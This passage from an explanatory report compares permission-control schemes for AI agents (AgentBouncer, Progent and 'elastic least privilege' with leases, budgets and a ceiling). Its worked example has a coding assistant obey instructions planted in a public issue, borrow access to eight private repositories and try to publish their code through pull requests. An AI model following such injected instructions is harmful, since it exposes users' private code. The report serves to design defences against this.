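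A mistake made for one task doesn't automatically carry over to the next, as a mistaken rule in a standing policy would, but the model may repeat it. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that an attacker can try to influence the model through the task description or the agent's stated reasons. AgentBouncer gives no formal guarantee, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary least-privilege access control.

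The log records each of the model's decisions with a one-sentence reason, and the owner can use it to look for mistakes. The owner could also turn frequently approved requests into preset rules to save time.

### Elastic least privilege: permissions on loan

Temporary permissions would let an agent do unusual work without keeping the access afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to manage such loans, but they haven't tested it with working agents. Their proposal has five main parts:

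- **The baseline** is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds.
- **The envelope**, which the owner sets, is the most the agent may hold without a change of policy.
- **The ceiling** contains operations and combinations of access that the agent must never have.
- **Leases** make borrowed permissions expire.
- **The budget** pays for borrowed permissions by the minute and refills over time.

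The ceiling in the example forbids an agent from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. An agent that has read sensitive data counts as having it until its session ends, even if it has returned the permission, because it may still retain what it read.

#### What a permission costs

The cost per minute of all borrowed permissions is

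*cost* = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

- *w* is the power of a permission. Reading counts 1, writing 3 and administration 9.
- *s* grows as the session approaches the forbidden combination. It is 1.5 if the session has one of the three elements and 3 if it has two. The system refuses the third at any price.
- *h* makes repeated requests dearer. It starts at 1, and every earlier request adds up to 0.25. Each addition halves every 30 minutes.

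The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Parkinson and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the model, and the example below comes from a short simulation.

#### Fixing a build

A coding assistant's baseline lets it read issues (users' reports and requests) in two public repositories. Strangers can write issues, so the session already has untrusted input and *s* is 1.5. At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in one of the repositories.

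The assistant first borrows read access to the code, which costs 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later, it knows what to change and borrows write access too. Writing to a public repository is a way to send data out, so *s* rises to 3. Because of the earlier request, *h* is 1.22 for the write permission. The new cost is

3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 units a minute.

After another six minutes, the assistant finishes and returns both permissions. It has used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units. An assistant that tried to save its budget would therefore hold write access for less time.

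#### Containing an attack

At minute 90, the assistant starts a new session to summarise issues in the other public repository. One issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it, and the assistant follows them.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92–99 | The assistant borrows read access to eight private repositories, one a minute. The total cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. |
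| 96 | It tries to publish code through a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository. The ceiling forbids this. |
| 100 | It can't afford a ninth repository, so the system asks the owner. Later requests join this one until it covers 22 repositories. |
| Just after 110 | The budget runs out, and the assistant loses access to all eight private repositories. |
| 125 | It tries another pull request. The ceiling still forbids it because the session has contained private data. |
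| 130 | The request to the owner expires. |

The ceiling prevented publication, but the assistant still gained read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. If somebody had wrongly labelled a tool as having no outside connection, the assistant could have sent their code out through it.

The budget limits how much extra access the assistant can hold and for how long. In any hour, the assistant can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units unless the owner adds more. It could still do serious damage within that limit. An attacker could also use up the budget to interrupt legitimate work. Some legitimate tasks, such as moving private code into a public repository, would need an exception from the owner.

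Nobody yet knows whether agents would plan around these costs. An enforced budget might work better than the privilege notes in the eight-model study, but it might also stop useful work.

#### Logged requests as evidence

The system logs each loan. If an agent borrows the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used. The owner decides in both cases, and the new baseline can't exceed the ceiling.

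In the earlier ten-run example, seven repairs used the registry, so with a threshold of 60% the system would suggest adding it. The owner can first check whether the cache would be enough, or keep giving the agent temporary registry access for each repair, because access that is acceptable for ten minutes may not be acceptable permanently.

Counting tasks also keeps one burst of requests from looking like regular demand. The attack above produced 30 requests for private repositories, all in one task.

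Silverlock likewise warns that "repeated denial alone proves very little". In his design, the system proposes wider access only if the denials coincide with failed work and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request.

### Comparison with a learned standing policy

| | Learned standing policy | Progent | AgentBouncer | Elastic least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability** | The same rules apply to every task | Enforcement is exact, but the model may write different rules for similar tasks | The model may judge the same request differently in another run | The rules are fixed, but loans depend on the remaining budget and earlier requests |
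| **Cost** | Observation and review in advance, usually little afterwards | Model calls during each task and some approvals | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task in the test | Unknown, plus the work of setting limits, labels and prices |
| **Ease of audit** | One policy to inspect before work begins | A readable policy for each task, with its later changes | Many separate decisions, with reasons for those the model made | Fixed limits to inspect and a log of loans |
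| **New tasks** | May block needs that weren't in the log | The model writes a new policy | The model judges requests that no preset rule or stored decision covers | The agent can borrow anything the envelope, ceiling and budget allow |

The best reason to grant permissions by task is that agents often get unfamiliar work. ActGov's learned policies blocked most of the work on an unfamiliar benchmark. Progent, which had no recorded runs to learn from, kept task completion on AgentDojo close to normal. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show how large the advantage is.

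The full AgentBouncer system would have a smaller advantage over a learned policy than it had over the preset rules alone in the earlier comparison. A policy learned from earlier repairs would almost certainly have let the agent edit source files, which the preset rules didn't allow.

A standing policy is easier to check because its owner can list every file it exposes before the agent starts. With Progent, 10,000 repairs a day would mean 10,000 initial policies, and the owner could read only a sample. With Silverlock's templates, the owner reads one policy for each kind of task, but someone has to write a template for each new kind. With AgentBouncer, the owner can inspect the preset rules beforehand but can see how the model judged the remaining requests only afterward, in the log.

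Deriving permissions from the task leaves open how the agent should do the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that different plans for the same goal can require different permissions. If Progent's model treats the registry as necessary for a repair, it will allow the registry even when the cache would be enough. A withdrawal test would still help the owner find out whether the repair works without the registry.

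The owner can also combine the approaches. Progent supports fixed policies that take precedence over those written for a task, so the build-repair agent's owner could permanently forbid reading the access keys. A standing policy could allow the agent to edit its own repository and run its tests, which nearly every repair needs. The agent could then request access to the registry and other repositories only for repairs that require it. Joos and Pradel likewise think a fixed policy may be enough for work with a known pattern. The log would only need to be long enough to show the common part of the work, and a rare need would lead to a request for approval instead of a failed repair.
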